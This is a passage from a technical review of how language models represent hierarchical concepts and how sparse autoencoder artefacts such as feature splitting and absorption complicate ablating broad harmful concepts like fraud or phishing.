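Park agreed in a reply that the first experiments lacked baselines, and added several. With a randomly chosen parent, the cosines were far from zero, so high dimension alone does not produce the result. Shuffling the word vectors, which destroys their meaning, still gave right angles as long as the parent's words included all the child's words, which supports the critics. The key test estimated parent and child from separate samples of their words, so that neither set contained the other. The cosines for shuffled vectors then fell to about −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near zero. This suggests that meaning does contribute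 something, but a developer who finds a right angle between two concepts learns little from it without baselines like these.

The right angles disappeared when Park and colleagues used the ordinary dot product without whitening. Projection normally uses that dot product, so a developer who wants the clean separation has to whiten first, and the whitening method applies only to the final layer.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, suggest that the geometry comes from how often words appear near each other in text. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to co-occur more; for example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". Nava and Wyart modelled this tendency with a formula in which co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance in the WordNet hierarchy. Vectors built from the formula alone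 reproduced the near-zero cosines. The angles were close to, but not exactly, 90 degrees, even with no noise in the model.

They also proved that in such vectors, broad splits, such as animals versus plants, account for more of the variation than fine ones, such as birds versus fish. Both simple word vectors and Gemma's vectors showed this ordering to a good approximation.

If the geometry comes from which words appear together, harmful concepts may fit it less neatly than animals do. "Phishing" often appears next to "spam filter" and "staff training", which are defences against phishing rather than kinds of it. By Nava and Wyart's account, appearing together should be enough to place the vectors for these terms close together. This is an extrapolation, since they tested only WordNet's hierarchy and left out words with several meanings.

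Sakata and colleagues studied the middle layers, where most interventions take place. They tested whether an edit to a direct parent carries over to higher ancestors, though they did not test for right angles. In one successful case, they changed the country of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia, though they had not edited the region or the continent.

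Across all the places tested in Llama 3.1 8B, edits meant to move a place to another continent produced the correct country 30% of the time, the correct region 56% of the time and the correct continent 63% of the time. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the region and continent stayed correct 85% of the time. So broad and narrow levels are linked roughly as a hierarchy requires, but not reliably.

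Reading a concept was also easier than changing it. In Qwen3 14B, the method identified an organism's correct parent category 80% of the time, but swapping the parent category worked only 12% of the time.

Sakata and colleagues' method learns a linear map from child concepts to parent concepts, and they also compared two ways of sharing that map across the hierarchy. When they trained one map for each depth and used it in every domain, including places, people and organisms, swaps succeeded 38% of the time. When they trained one map for each domain and used it at every depth, swaps succeeded 51% of the time. Domain made more difference than depth, so a method that works for broad concepts in one domain may fail for equally broad concepts in another.

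### Broad distinctions first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains why a network might learn to separate broad categories before narrow ones. It analyses a deep linear network, which passes its input through two layers of weights with nothing nonlinear between them. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to produce its properties, such as being able to fly.

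Saxe and colleagues break the table of items and properties into independent distinctions by singular value decomposition. Each distinction has a strength s, which is larger when it explains more of the table. If all the weights start out small, the network learns a distinction of strength s in a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Here τ sets the pace of learning and ε is the small starting value. Strong distinctions therefore come first.

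For example, a network might learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own. The decomposition gives a strength of √7 for what all four share, √3 for animals against plants, and 1 each for canary against salmon and oak against rose. With ε at 0.01, the learning times for these three strengths are about 2.1τ, 3.0τ and 4.6τ. The network therefore learns to distinguish animals from plants well before it learns to distinguish a canary from a salmon.

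The network also learns each distinction rather suddenly, after a long period of little apparent change. Both effects depend on depth. At any given moment, a network with a single layer of weights has learned every distinction to the same degree.

Real language models are nonlinear and learn from running text rather than a table. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) comes closer to these conditions by studying a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, trained on an artificial grammar whose words fell into nested categories. By training step 69,000, the middle-level categories had formed but the narrowest had not. The narrowest had formed by step 134,000.

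Language models trained on real text do not always learn the general before the specific. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed features through training and found that early ones mostly detect specific word forms, such as suffixes and irregular plurals, while more abstract features for grammar and meaning come later. This does not contradict Saxe and colleagues, because a suffix is not a subcategory of a broader concept.

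### Naming habits and internal structure

The naming results don't show that the basic level is special inside a model, or that it is therefore a natural place to intervene. People mostly wrote "chair" in the training data, so a language model that copied this habit would do well on Sawyer and colleagues' test regardless of how it organised its concepts.

The way an image network groups concepts can depend on the labels used to train it. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) compared two networks of the same design, one trained on 1,000 narrow labels, such as breeds of dog, and the other on 308 basic ones. The network trained on narrow labels scattered dogs over several clusters, while the one trained on basic labels put them in a single cluster. The network with basic labels also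 separated natural things from artificial ones, although its labels did not include that division.

The internal similarities of the network trained with basic labels explained 57% of the variation in people's similarity ratings, compared with 38% for the network trained with narrow labels. Further training with basic labels raised the narrow-label network to 57%, and further training with narrow labels lowered the basic-label network to 41%. The pictures and the network's design were not enough on their own to produce a basic level.

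Vision models can also learn human-like structure from labels far broader than basic ones such as "dog" or "chair". *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that a model trained to sort images into eight classes matched people's similarity judgements better than one trained on 1,000 classes, for more than 80% of the concepts tested.

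A model might still favour the middle level internally. If so, "dog" should be easier to read from the activations, or to change cleanly, than both "animal" and "poodle". The work on geometry gives no sign of this advantage. Park and colleagues' theorem treats every parent and child alike, and in Nava and Wyart's account the broadest splits are the strongest. Sakata and colleagues' edits to places succeeded more often at higher levels, though countries, regions and continents have no agreed basic level. None of these studies compares the same intervention on "animal", "dog" and "poodle" in one model. Until one does, a chatbot calling a message "phishing" is a weak reason to expect phishing to be a cleaner target than the broader category of fraud or the narrower one of fake bank messages.

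## Why do larger dictionaries replace broad features with narrow ones?

An SAE gives a developer a fixed list of latents to act on. In larger dictionaries, many of the broad latents disappear from that list, and several narrower ones replace each of them. The "San Francisco" latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, discussed earlier, are an example of this feature splitting.

The best-known early example, from 2023, involved base64, which writes computer files as strings of letters and digits. Leask and colleagues recount that a small dictionary had one latent for base64 text, while a larger one had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Similarly, latents for particular kinds of mathematics replaced latents for mathematical text in general. A year later, Templeton and colleagues found that large dictionaries had latents for individual chemical elements that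 smaller ones lacked.

The researchers who reported the base64 example conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the model's "true features", but later work gives good reasons to doubt this. If the conjecture is right, a developer looking for the right level should train the largest dictionary their budget allows.

### How the loss favours narrow latents

The cause is the sparsity penalty in the SAE's loss, λ times the total strength of the active latents. Suppose a model represents phishing as (1, 0.5, 0) and investment scams as (1, 0, 0.5). The first number stands for what the two crimes have in common as fraud, and the other two for what is particular to each. With λ at 0.1, and each latent firing at the strength that rebuilds the activation best, three possible dictionaries compare like this:

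| Latents in the dictionary | Active at once | Reconstruction error | Total strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | 0.125 | 1.06 | 0.231 |
| Fraud, phishing's own part, investment scams' own part | 2 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.150 |
| Phishing, investment scams | 1 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.112 |

A single fraud latent points at the average of the two crimes and reconstructs neither exactly. With room for a second latent, the dictionary can have one for each crime and reconstruct both. It could also reconstruct both by keeping the fraud latent and adding a latent for what is specific to each crime, but then two latents have to fire for each crime. That dictionary has a higher loss than the one with two narrow latents, even though it has three latents, so training tends to drop the broad one.

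*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this result is general. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another one does. A latent for what distinguishes phishing from other fraud would break that rule, because it would fire only when the fraud latent does. Dorrell concludes that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". The mathematics describes an idealised dictionary without an encoder, but real SAEs also met Dorrell's conditions on their own training data, and failed them more as the data became less similar to it.

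Splitting is therefore poor evidence about what the model represents. In the example above, the model represents fraud in general, but the best dictionary has no latent for it. The missing latent may even be the important one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, although the model's behaviour may depend on the broad category.

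A dictionary can have a lower loss without having found better features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy case in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents.

In principle, splitting can go on until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. Dorrell's analysis of this limit holds once a dictionary has N(N+1)/2 latents for N activations. That is about 500,000 latents for 1,000 activations, so no practical SAE comes close.

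### Composition

The sparsity penalty can also join unrelated features, a process researchers call composition. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one.

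If blue and square are perpendicular directions of length one, the six-latent dictionary needs a total strength of 2 to rebuild a blue square, while the nine-latent dictionary needs √2, or about 1.41. The nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss, even though the six latents are closer to what the network represents.

The same could happen with scams and languages. Twenty latents would be enough to describe ten kinds of scam in ten languages, but a large dictionary could lower its sparsity penalty by using a hundred, one for each pairing. To ablate one kind of scam, a developer would then have to find ten latents, one for each language.

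### What a larger dictionary adds

To measure how much of a larger dictionary is new, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They also used two existing SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Their method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checks the reconstruction error:

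1. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent.
2. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now adds it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and swap it in for its older counterparts instead of adding it.

Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by their decoder directions. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. This rule of thumb predicted fairly well whether adding a latent would help.

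Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them to the smallest dictionary cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%. One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Chance differences between training runs can't explain most of these novel latents, because when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents had a close match.

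The other 879 latents represent information the smaller dictionary already captured, but usually more sparsely. Some are narrower versions of a single latent from the smaller dictionary, as in the base64 example. Others closely resemble several of its latents, which suggests that they combine those latents.

From the smallest dictionary in the series to the largest, the number of latents grew 128-fold, but the average number firing on a token rose only from 35 to 44. The average latent therefore went from firing on about one token in 22 to about one in 2,200. This drop comes partly from novel latents for rare things and partly from splitting and composition.

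Common concepts are much more likely to get their own latents. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each of their three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a large sample. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have an even chance only in a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million.

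This matters for safety work because harmful concepts can be rare in ordinary text. A dictionary might be too small to have a latent for fake bank messages but already too large to have one for fraud. Other latents may still represent these concepts in combination. For example, Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

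### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues also tested whether the narrow latents in a large dictionary are basic units. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE used about four of its 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The latent for the Android operating system combined meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest equivalent from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

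The meta-latents explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition misses almost half of what makes these latents different from one another. Leask and colleagues also tested whether the meta-latents make sense to a reader. They gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options came from random latents, so the model often needed only to recognise the general subject. The test doesn't show that the meta-latents would distinguish Einstein from another German physicist.

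Stitching and meta-SAEs are evidence against a single correct level of granularity. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Small dictionaries are incomplete, and large ones contain latents that are not atomic. An intermediate size doesn't solve the problem, because the extra latents that let training add missing concepts also let it split and combine existing ones. A meta-SAE doesn't solve it either, because someone has to choose its size too.

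The evidence comes from two small models and dictionaries with fewer than 100,000 latents. But the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had the same two problems, as the examples of San Francisco and the London boroughs showed.

No single dictionary size worked best in practice either. Leask and colleagues used single latents to classify texts in eight datasets, for example by the sentiment of a review, and the effect of dictionary size varied across them.

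### Detecting a split

A developer can check for splitting with k-sparse probing, which Chanin and colleagues used on words' first letters. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use only k latents. To choose them, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, then kept the k latents with the largest weights. They raised k from 1 to 15 and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They counted a split when one extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

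In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, the score for the letter L jumped when k went from one to two. One of the two latents tracked lower-case "l" and the other tracked upper-case "L". The score for N barely changed, so one latent was nearly enough to identify it. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this sort of split a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to find and some tasks need the distinction.

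However, the threshold can hide small splits. Suppose one latent fires on 90% of phishing messages and on nothing else. Its F1 is 0.95, and a second latent that fires on the remaining 10% raises it to 1, which counts as a split. If the first latent fires on 95% instead, its F1 is 0.974, and the second latent adds only 0.026. This would not count as a split, although ablating the first latent would not affect one phishing message in twenty. For rare but serious harms, a developer should test recall on each subtype separately.

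### Sparsity and other methods

The number of active latents per token also affects splitting. Chanin and colleagues found more splits in SAEs with fewer active latents, as one would expect if sparsity drives splitting.

A toy experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) seems to point the other way. The paper compares splitting to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The experiment used a network of 64 neurons trained on three simple tasks, so the number of meaningful features had a known limit. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing at every size tested. With a penalty of 10, the features disappeared.

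The two results don't strictly conflict, because Chanin and colleagues counted latents for each letter and the toy experiment counted features overall. But they mean that adjusting the sparsity penalty doesn't reliably keep a broad latent from splitting.

Decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations may cause less splitting. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They look for parts that add up to the original weights, and require that any combination of the parts an input doesn't need can be removed without changing the output. This requirement should prevent splitting, and their method did split less than transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. So far they have applied it only to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

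### Narrow latents in a safety domain

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, searched for safety-related latents in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained SAEs on questions and answers about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism, and sorted the latents in four steps:

1. They had a language model rewrite harmful queries without the harmful concept, changing as little else as possible. In one pair, the "terrorist organizations" that seize a military camp in a shooting game became "enemy forces". The evaluation set had 10,000 such pairs.
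2. They recorded which latents fired on each version and worked out each latent's precision and recall, with the original queries as the true cases.
3. They kept latents with precision above 0.75 and recall above 0.2.
4. A reasoning model wrote a label for each remaining latent. To check the label, they had a model predict from it where the latent would fire, and compared the predictions with the real firings.

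This produced 1,758 safety-related latents from five layers, 309 of them related to pornography. The labels Weng and colleagues show for these 309 are often very narrow, such as adult content platforms, addresses of adult websites, slang for sex workers and Chinese adult content titles. The 309 latents probably represent fewer than 309 separate concepts, since each layer has its own SAE and the same concept can appear in several.

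Weng and colleagues set the recall threshold low because they expected a typical latent to represent one part of a broader theme, with high precision and low recall. A latent could therefore qualify as safety-related while missing almost four-fifths of the queries about its theme. A low threshold is sensible for building a catalogue, but a developer who ablated one of these latents could cover very little of the theme.

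Weng and colleagues didn't vary dictionary size. All their SAEs had 20,480 latents, and they varied how many could be active at once. They tried most settings on the output of the MLP, one of the two main parts of a layer, and one on the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. At layer 17 the results were:

| Activations used | Active latents allowed | Safety-related latents found |
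|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 366 |
| MLP output | 200 | 1,160 |
| MLP output | 500 | 775 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 264 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 505 |

The setting with the most safety-related latents also gave the most detailed breakdown of pornography. Weng and colleagues suggest that because safety concepts are rare, fewer latents specialise in them as the limit rises beyond that point. Two developers with dictionaries of the same size could therefore find quite different levels of detail.

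In a smaller test, Weng and colleagues asked the model about 20 pornographic websites and found three latents that closely tracked adult content. These latents barely fired on OnlyFans, even though the model confidently classed it as an adult site. Other latents may have carried the information, or the model may have linked the site only weakly to explicit content. Either way, ablating the three latents would have had little effect on how the model handled OnlyFans.

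### Choosing a latent means choosing a level

If someone searches a dictionary for "fraud" and ablates the best-matching feature, the breadth of the intervention depends on the dictionary. The feature might cover fraud in general in a small dictionary but only investment scams in a larger one, even if a vague label suggests that it covers more.

In the earlier example, one dictionary has separate latents for phishing and investment scams. Ablating its phishing latent removes both what represents fraud in general and what is specific to phishing from a phishing passage, but does nothing to a passage about investment scams. Ablating one latent therefore can't remove fraud from both passages, or remove only what is specific to phishing.

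Projecting out the phishing latent's direction has a much wider effect. This direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the investment-scam latent's direction, so projection also shortens the investment-scam vector to 0.6 of its original length. So a developer can use the same latent for a narrow or a fairly broad intervention, depending on the operation.

Split latents can also share a concept's effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) analyzes this for attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens. If a concept splits, each new latent carries a scaled-down version of the original signal, so ablating one latent leaves the rest of the signal in place. The paper offers this splitting as one possible reason why a smaller share of latents passed its tests in a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary than in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary half the size.

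Ablating more latents helps only if the number ablated grows as features split. Leask and colleagues ablated up to 50 latents per concept in their GPT-2 dictionaries and measured how well the damage was confined to that concept. Scores tended to fall as dictionaries grew, though not steadily. One likely reason is that 50 narrow latents cover less of a concept than 50 broad ones.

A developer who wants to act on phishing should therefore start from labelled examples of phishing and add latents until the probe's recall stops improving on every subtype that matters. Even then, the set may miss some phishing without the developer noticing, because of absorption.

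## What does absorption do to an intervention on a broad feature?

Feature absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting, in which the broad latent disappears from the dictionary and a developer who searches for it can see that it is missing. With absorption, the broad latent remains and its label fits most of the texts on which it fires, but it does not fire on some cases that the label covers. On those cases, a narrower latent fires and supplies the broad concept's direction along with its own, so ablating the broad latent has no effect on them.

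### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues, who named absorption, describe a clear case in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with a respectable F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe reading the same activations classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 fires instead. Judging by the texts that activate it, this latent represents only variants of "short".

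The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

To check that the model uses this small component, they asked Gemma for the first letters of words and measured its raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the wrong ones. On "short", ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. They then projected the probe's direction out of latent 1085 and ablated what was left, which had no significant effect. So on this word, the model's knowledge of the first letter depended on the S component of the "short" latent.

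### Why training leaves gaps

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the problem in a toy model with four features whose directions were at right angles. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents, enough for one per feature. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", and kept its overall frequency at 5%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 added the directions of both features. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

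The proof that this lowers the loss is short. Let p be the parent's direction and c the child's own part, both of length one and at right angles. An input contains either p alone or p + c. Now take two latents whose weights depend on a number δ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

w₁ = p − δc, d₁ = p

w₂ = c, d₂ = c + δp

1. On an input with the parent alone, the first latent fires at strength 1 and the second stays silent. The reconstruction is p, which is exact.
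2. On an input with the child, the first latent fires at 1 − δ and the second at 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + c + δp = p + c, which is also exact.
3. The reconstruction error is therefore zero for every δ, but the total strength on a child input is 2 − δ. If a share q₁ of inputs has the parent alone and a share q₂ has the child too, the average strength is q₁ + q₂(2 − δ).

With the toy model's frequencies, q₁ is 0.20 and q₂ is 0.05, so the average strength falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The penalty is proportional to strength, so training favours absorption.

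The proof slightly overstates the advantage of absorption, because d₂ gets longer as δ grows, and a longer direction needs less strength. In the many SAEs that fix every decoder direction at length one, the total strength on a child input is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. The proof also compares only dictionaries of this one form, but Dorrell has a more general result that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when another does, which also rules out the arrangement without absorption.

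The saving is proportional to q₂, the frequency of the child, which suggests that a broad latent is most likely to miss its common subtypes. That would be a problem for safety work, because those subtypes may account for most of the harm.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of feature 0 vary, its latent fired at about 0.22 on inputs that also contained feature 1, compared with 1 when feature 0 was alone, and did not fire if feature 0 was weak. When they let feature 1 occur without feature 0 in 5% of its appearances, the latent for feature 0 fired at 0.67 on inputs containing both. With partial absorption, ablating the parent's latent would remove only part of the parent. The second experiment may be closer to real concepts, which rarely imply each other strictly. For example, a staff exercise can contain a phishing message without anyone committing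 fraud.

Absorption can also occur without a penalty on activation strength. It appeared in a toy SAE that instead limits how many latents can be active, because using one fewer latent for one feature leaves one available for another.

### Ablating, projecting and subtracting

Suppose a model represents fraud as p = (1, 0) and what is specific to fake bank messages as c = (0, 1). A developer has labelled one latent "fraud", and it writes p. An absorbing latent, labelled "fake bank messages", writes p + c. A forged invoice has the activation (1, 0), and only the "fraud" latent fires on it. A fake bank message has the activation (1, 1), and only the absorbing latent fires on it.

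| Operation | Forged invoice, (1, 0), becomes | Fake bank message, (1, 1), becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the fraud latent | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Ablate the fake bank message latent | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Ablate both latents | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Project out p | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Subtract c wherever the narrow latent fires | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Project out the narrow latent's direction, p + c | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |

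Ablating the fraud latent does not affect the fake bank message. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 fraudulent requests were for fake bank messages, so the ablation would affect at most 90. If every kind of phishing had an absorbing latent, the ablation would affect only 60. A test on forged invoices and pyramid schemes would not reveal the gap.

Ablating the narrow latent instead removes too much, as with the split latents for phishing and investment scams. The model loses fraud along with what is specific to fake bank messages, so if a user pasted in a suspicious message and asked whether it was genuine, the model might no longer recognise it as fraud. Ablating both latents fixes the coverage problem only if the developer has found every absorbing latent, and it also removes what is specific to fake bank messages.

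Projecting out p and subtracting c avoid these faults if the directions are right. In the toy model, the directions are easy to find because absorption changes when the broad latent fires but not its decoder direction. The developer can therefore use the fraud latent's decoder direction as p, and find c by removing p from the narrow latent's direction.

The decoder is less reliable in a real SAE. The figures for "short" imply a cosine of about 0.6 between latent 6510's decoder and the probe's direction for S, so projecting out the decoder would still leave about 0.8 of that direction's length. A direction estimated from labelled examples is probably safer, as long as the examples include the subtypes that the broad latent misses. Projection still weakens harmless concepts that overlap with p.

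Steering also avoids the gap. Subtracting a multiple of p changes a fake bank message whether or not the fraud latent fires on it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the personas of an AI assistant, tests latents by steering for a related reason. If several latents carry a behaviour, ablating one understates that latent's role, while adding its direction still brings out the behaviour. The paper also cautions that steering pushes activations outside their normal range and that its choice of steering strength is only a convention. A clear steering effect therefore doesn't mean that ablating the same latent will work.

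Chanin and colleagues ran one experiment close to a practical intervention. They set the latent for a word's first letter to zero, turned on the latent for a different letter at its usual strength, and checked which letter Gemma then named. In the best SAEs for layers 7 to 9, the swap worked well on average, but it completely changed Gemma's answer for some words and had no effect for others. It also worked better in SAEs with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000. Absorption would produce this pattern, though the experiment didn't separate it from other reasons why a latent might fail to activate on a word.

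### How often it happens

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues followed these steps for each letter:

1. They used k-sparse probes to find the main latent for the letter, or all the main latents if it had split.
2. They collected the words that a linear probe on the full activations classified correctly but on which none of the main latents fired.
3. They estimated the effect of ablating each latent on those words. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction and beat the runner-up by at least 1.0.

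The absorption rate is then

absorption rate = absorbed words / words that the probe classifies correctly

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some for small Qwen and Llama models. Rates were higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. The measure probably underestimates the problem, since it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will write its answer.

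*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) restates these failures in terms of sets. It treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. In a split, several small sets with little overlap cover roughly what one large set covered before. In absorption, the set for the parent's latent leaves out part of the child concept's set.

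They measured absorption on the same letter task in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using a version of the test that doesn't need ablation. Half were Top-K SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents on each token. Top-K SAEs with 65,000 latents and 20 to 40 active at once had average absorption rates of 22–32%. The average was never above 2.4% in Top-K SAEs with 160 or more active latents.

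Allowing more latents to fire therefore almost eliminates absorption, but the broad latents then become too broad. In Top-K SAEs with 65,000 latents, the results were:

| Average number of active latents | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the letter's latent fires when a narrower one does | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a narrower latent fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
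| Precision of the letter's latent | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| Number of letters for which it fires on at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

With 640 active latents, ablating the latent for one letter would reach nearly all the cases where a narrower latent fires, but about five in six of the affected tokens would start with another letter. Of the three settings, 160 active latents gives the best F1 score, but it is only 0.55. If a fraud latent behaved similarly, a developer could adjust sparsity to trade missed fraud against collateral damage, but wouldn't find a setting that avoids both.

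A latent can miss cases for reasons other than absorption. Some SAEs that penalise activation strength and have few active latents had no usable latent for a letter, so no other latent had taken over from it. Gemma also represents the first letter of some words only weakly. The main latents missed 84 Indonesian verbs starting with "ber" that the probe could still classify, and only one of these misses was due to absorption. Across SAEs, the rate of misses had a correlation of only 0.15 with absorption, while the rate of misses on which another latent for the letter fired had a correlation of 0.95. A developer who finds that a fraud latent misses some cases should therefore check whether another latent fires in its place before trying to ablate that one too.

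A broad feature may have many absorbing latents. In the Top-K SAE with 65,000 latents and 40 active, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and the 26 most important accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. Many represent a single word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem".

Absorbing latents also tend to fire on tokens outside the parent concept. In the SAEs with the most absorption, about half the tokens they fired on did not start with the relevant letter. In one dictionary of about 4,000 latents, the main latent for S missed 682 tokens, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including in "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with S. Ablating it along with the S latent would catch more S tokens but also affect many tokens that don't start with S.

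By analogy, the latent that absorbs fraud on fake bank messages might represent bank messages in general, in which case ablating it would damage the model's handling of genuine alerts. This kind of overlap conflicts with the usual account of absorption, in which the absorbing latent represents a subtype of the parent concept. It is also a problem for any plan to cover a broad concept by ablating every latent that absorbs it.

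Nearly all of these measurements concern spelling, where correct labels are easy to get. Zhang and colleagues also tested 16 word lists, such as weekdays, months and occupations. Weekdays had their own latent, but it lay outside the one that best covered words about time. A list's latent lay outside the broader group's latent in 60% of the comparisons between the two, against 13% for random word sets of the same size. So broad latents for meaning have gaps too. Nobody has yet measured absorption for fraud or other harmful concepts.

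The standard benchmarks don't help much in judging how much absorption harms real interventions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited two common scores based on ablation. One of them, targeted probe perturbation, ablates the latents most important to one concept and checks whether classifiers for that concept suffer more than classifiers for related ones. With 500 latents ablated, scores fell as SAE training went on, which would make an untrained SAE look better. With 50, repeated runs on the same SAE varied by 23% of the average score. Chanin concludes that neither score should be used to evaluate SAEs. This also weakens the evidence from Leask and colleagues' ablations in dictionaries of different sizes, because they compared damage in a similar way. The audit left out the absorption rate because that metric diagnoses one failure and isn't a general measure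 of quality.

### When children merge into a parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" to mean something close to the reverse. Several child concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, merge into a shared direction for fruit and lose their separate latents. The broad latent then covers all the children, and the narrow targets are missing from the dictionary.

Their theory predicts when merging is the cheaper option. The parent has a direction v of length one, and each child adds its own part of length α, at right angles to v and to the other children's parts. If k children are present together, the activation is k times v plus those k parts. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent, which leaves two simple choices:

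- A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs the input exactly, at a cost of λk.
- A dictionary with only a parent latent uses one latent and loses the children's own parts, at a cost of λ + α²k.

The parent latent is at least as cheap when λ + α²k ≤ λk, so the boundary is

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

With α² at 0.25, the boundary is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. Merging becomes easier as more children appear together and as the parts specific to each child get smaller. With one child, merging never has an advantage, because a child latent incurs no more penalty than a parent latent and leaves no error. A message that involves only one kind of fraud is a one-child case, so the theory gives little reason to expect its narrow latents to merge.

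In simulations, the boundary fell within about 5% of its predicted position in all 30 settings. This only weakly supports the prediction, because the simulations mostly recomputed the same two costs on random samples. SAEs trained on the simulated data were a better test, and they switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

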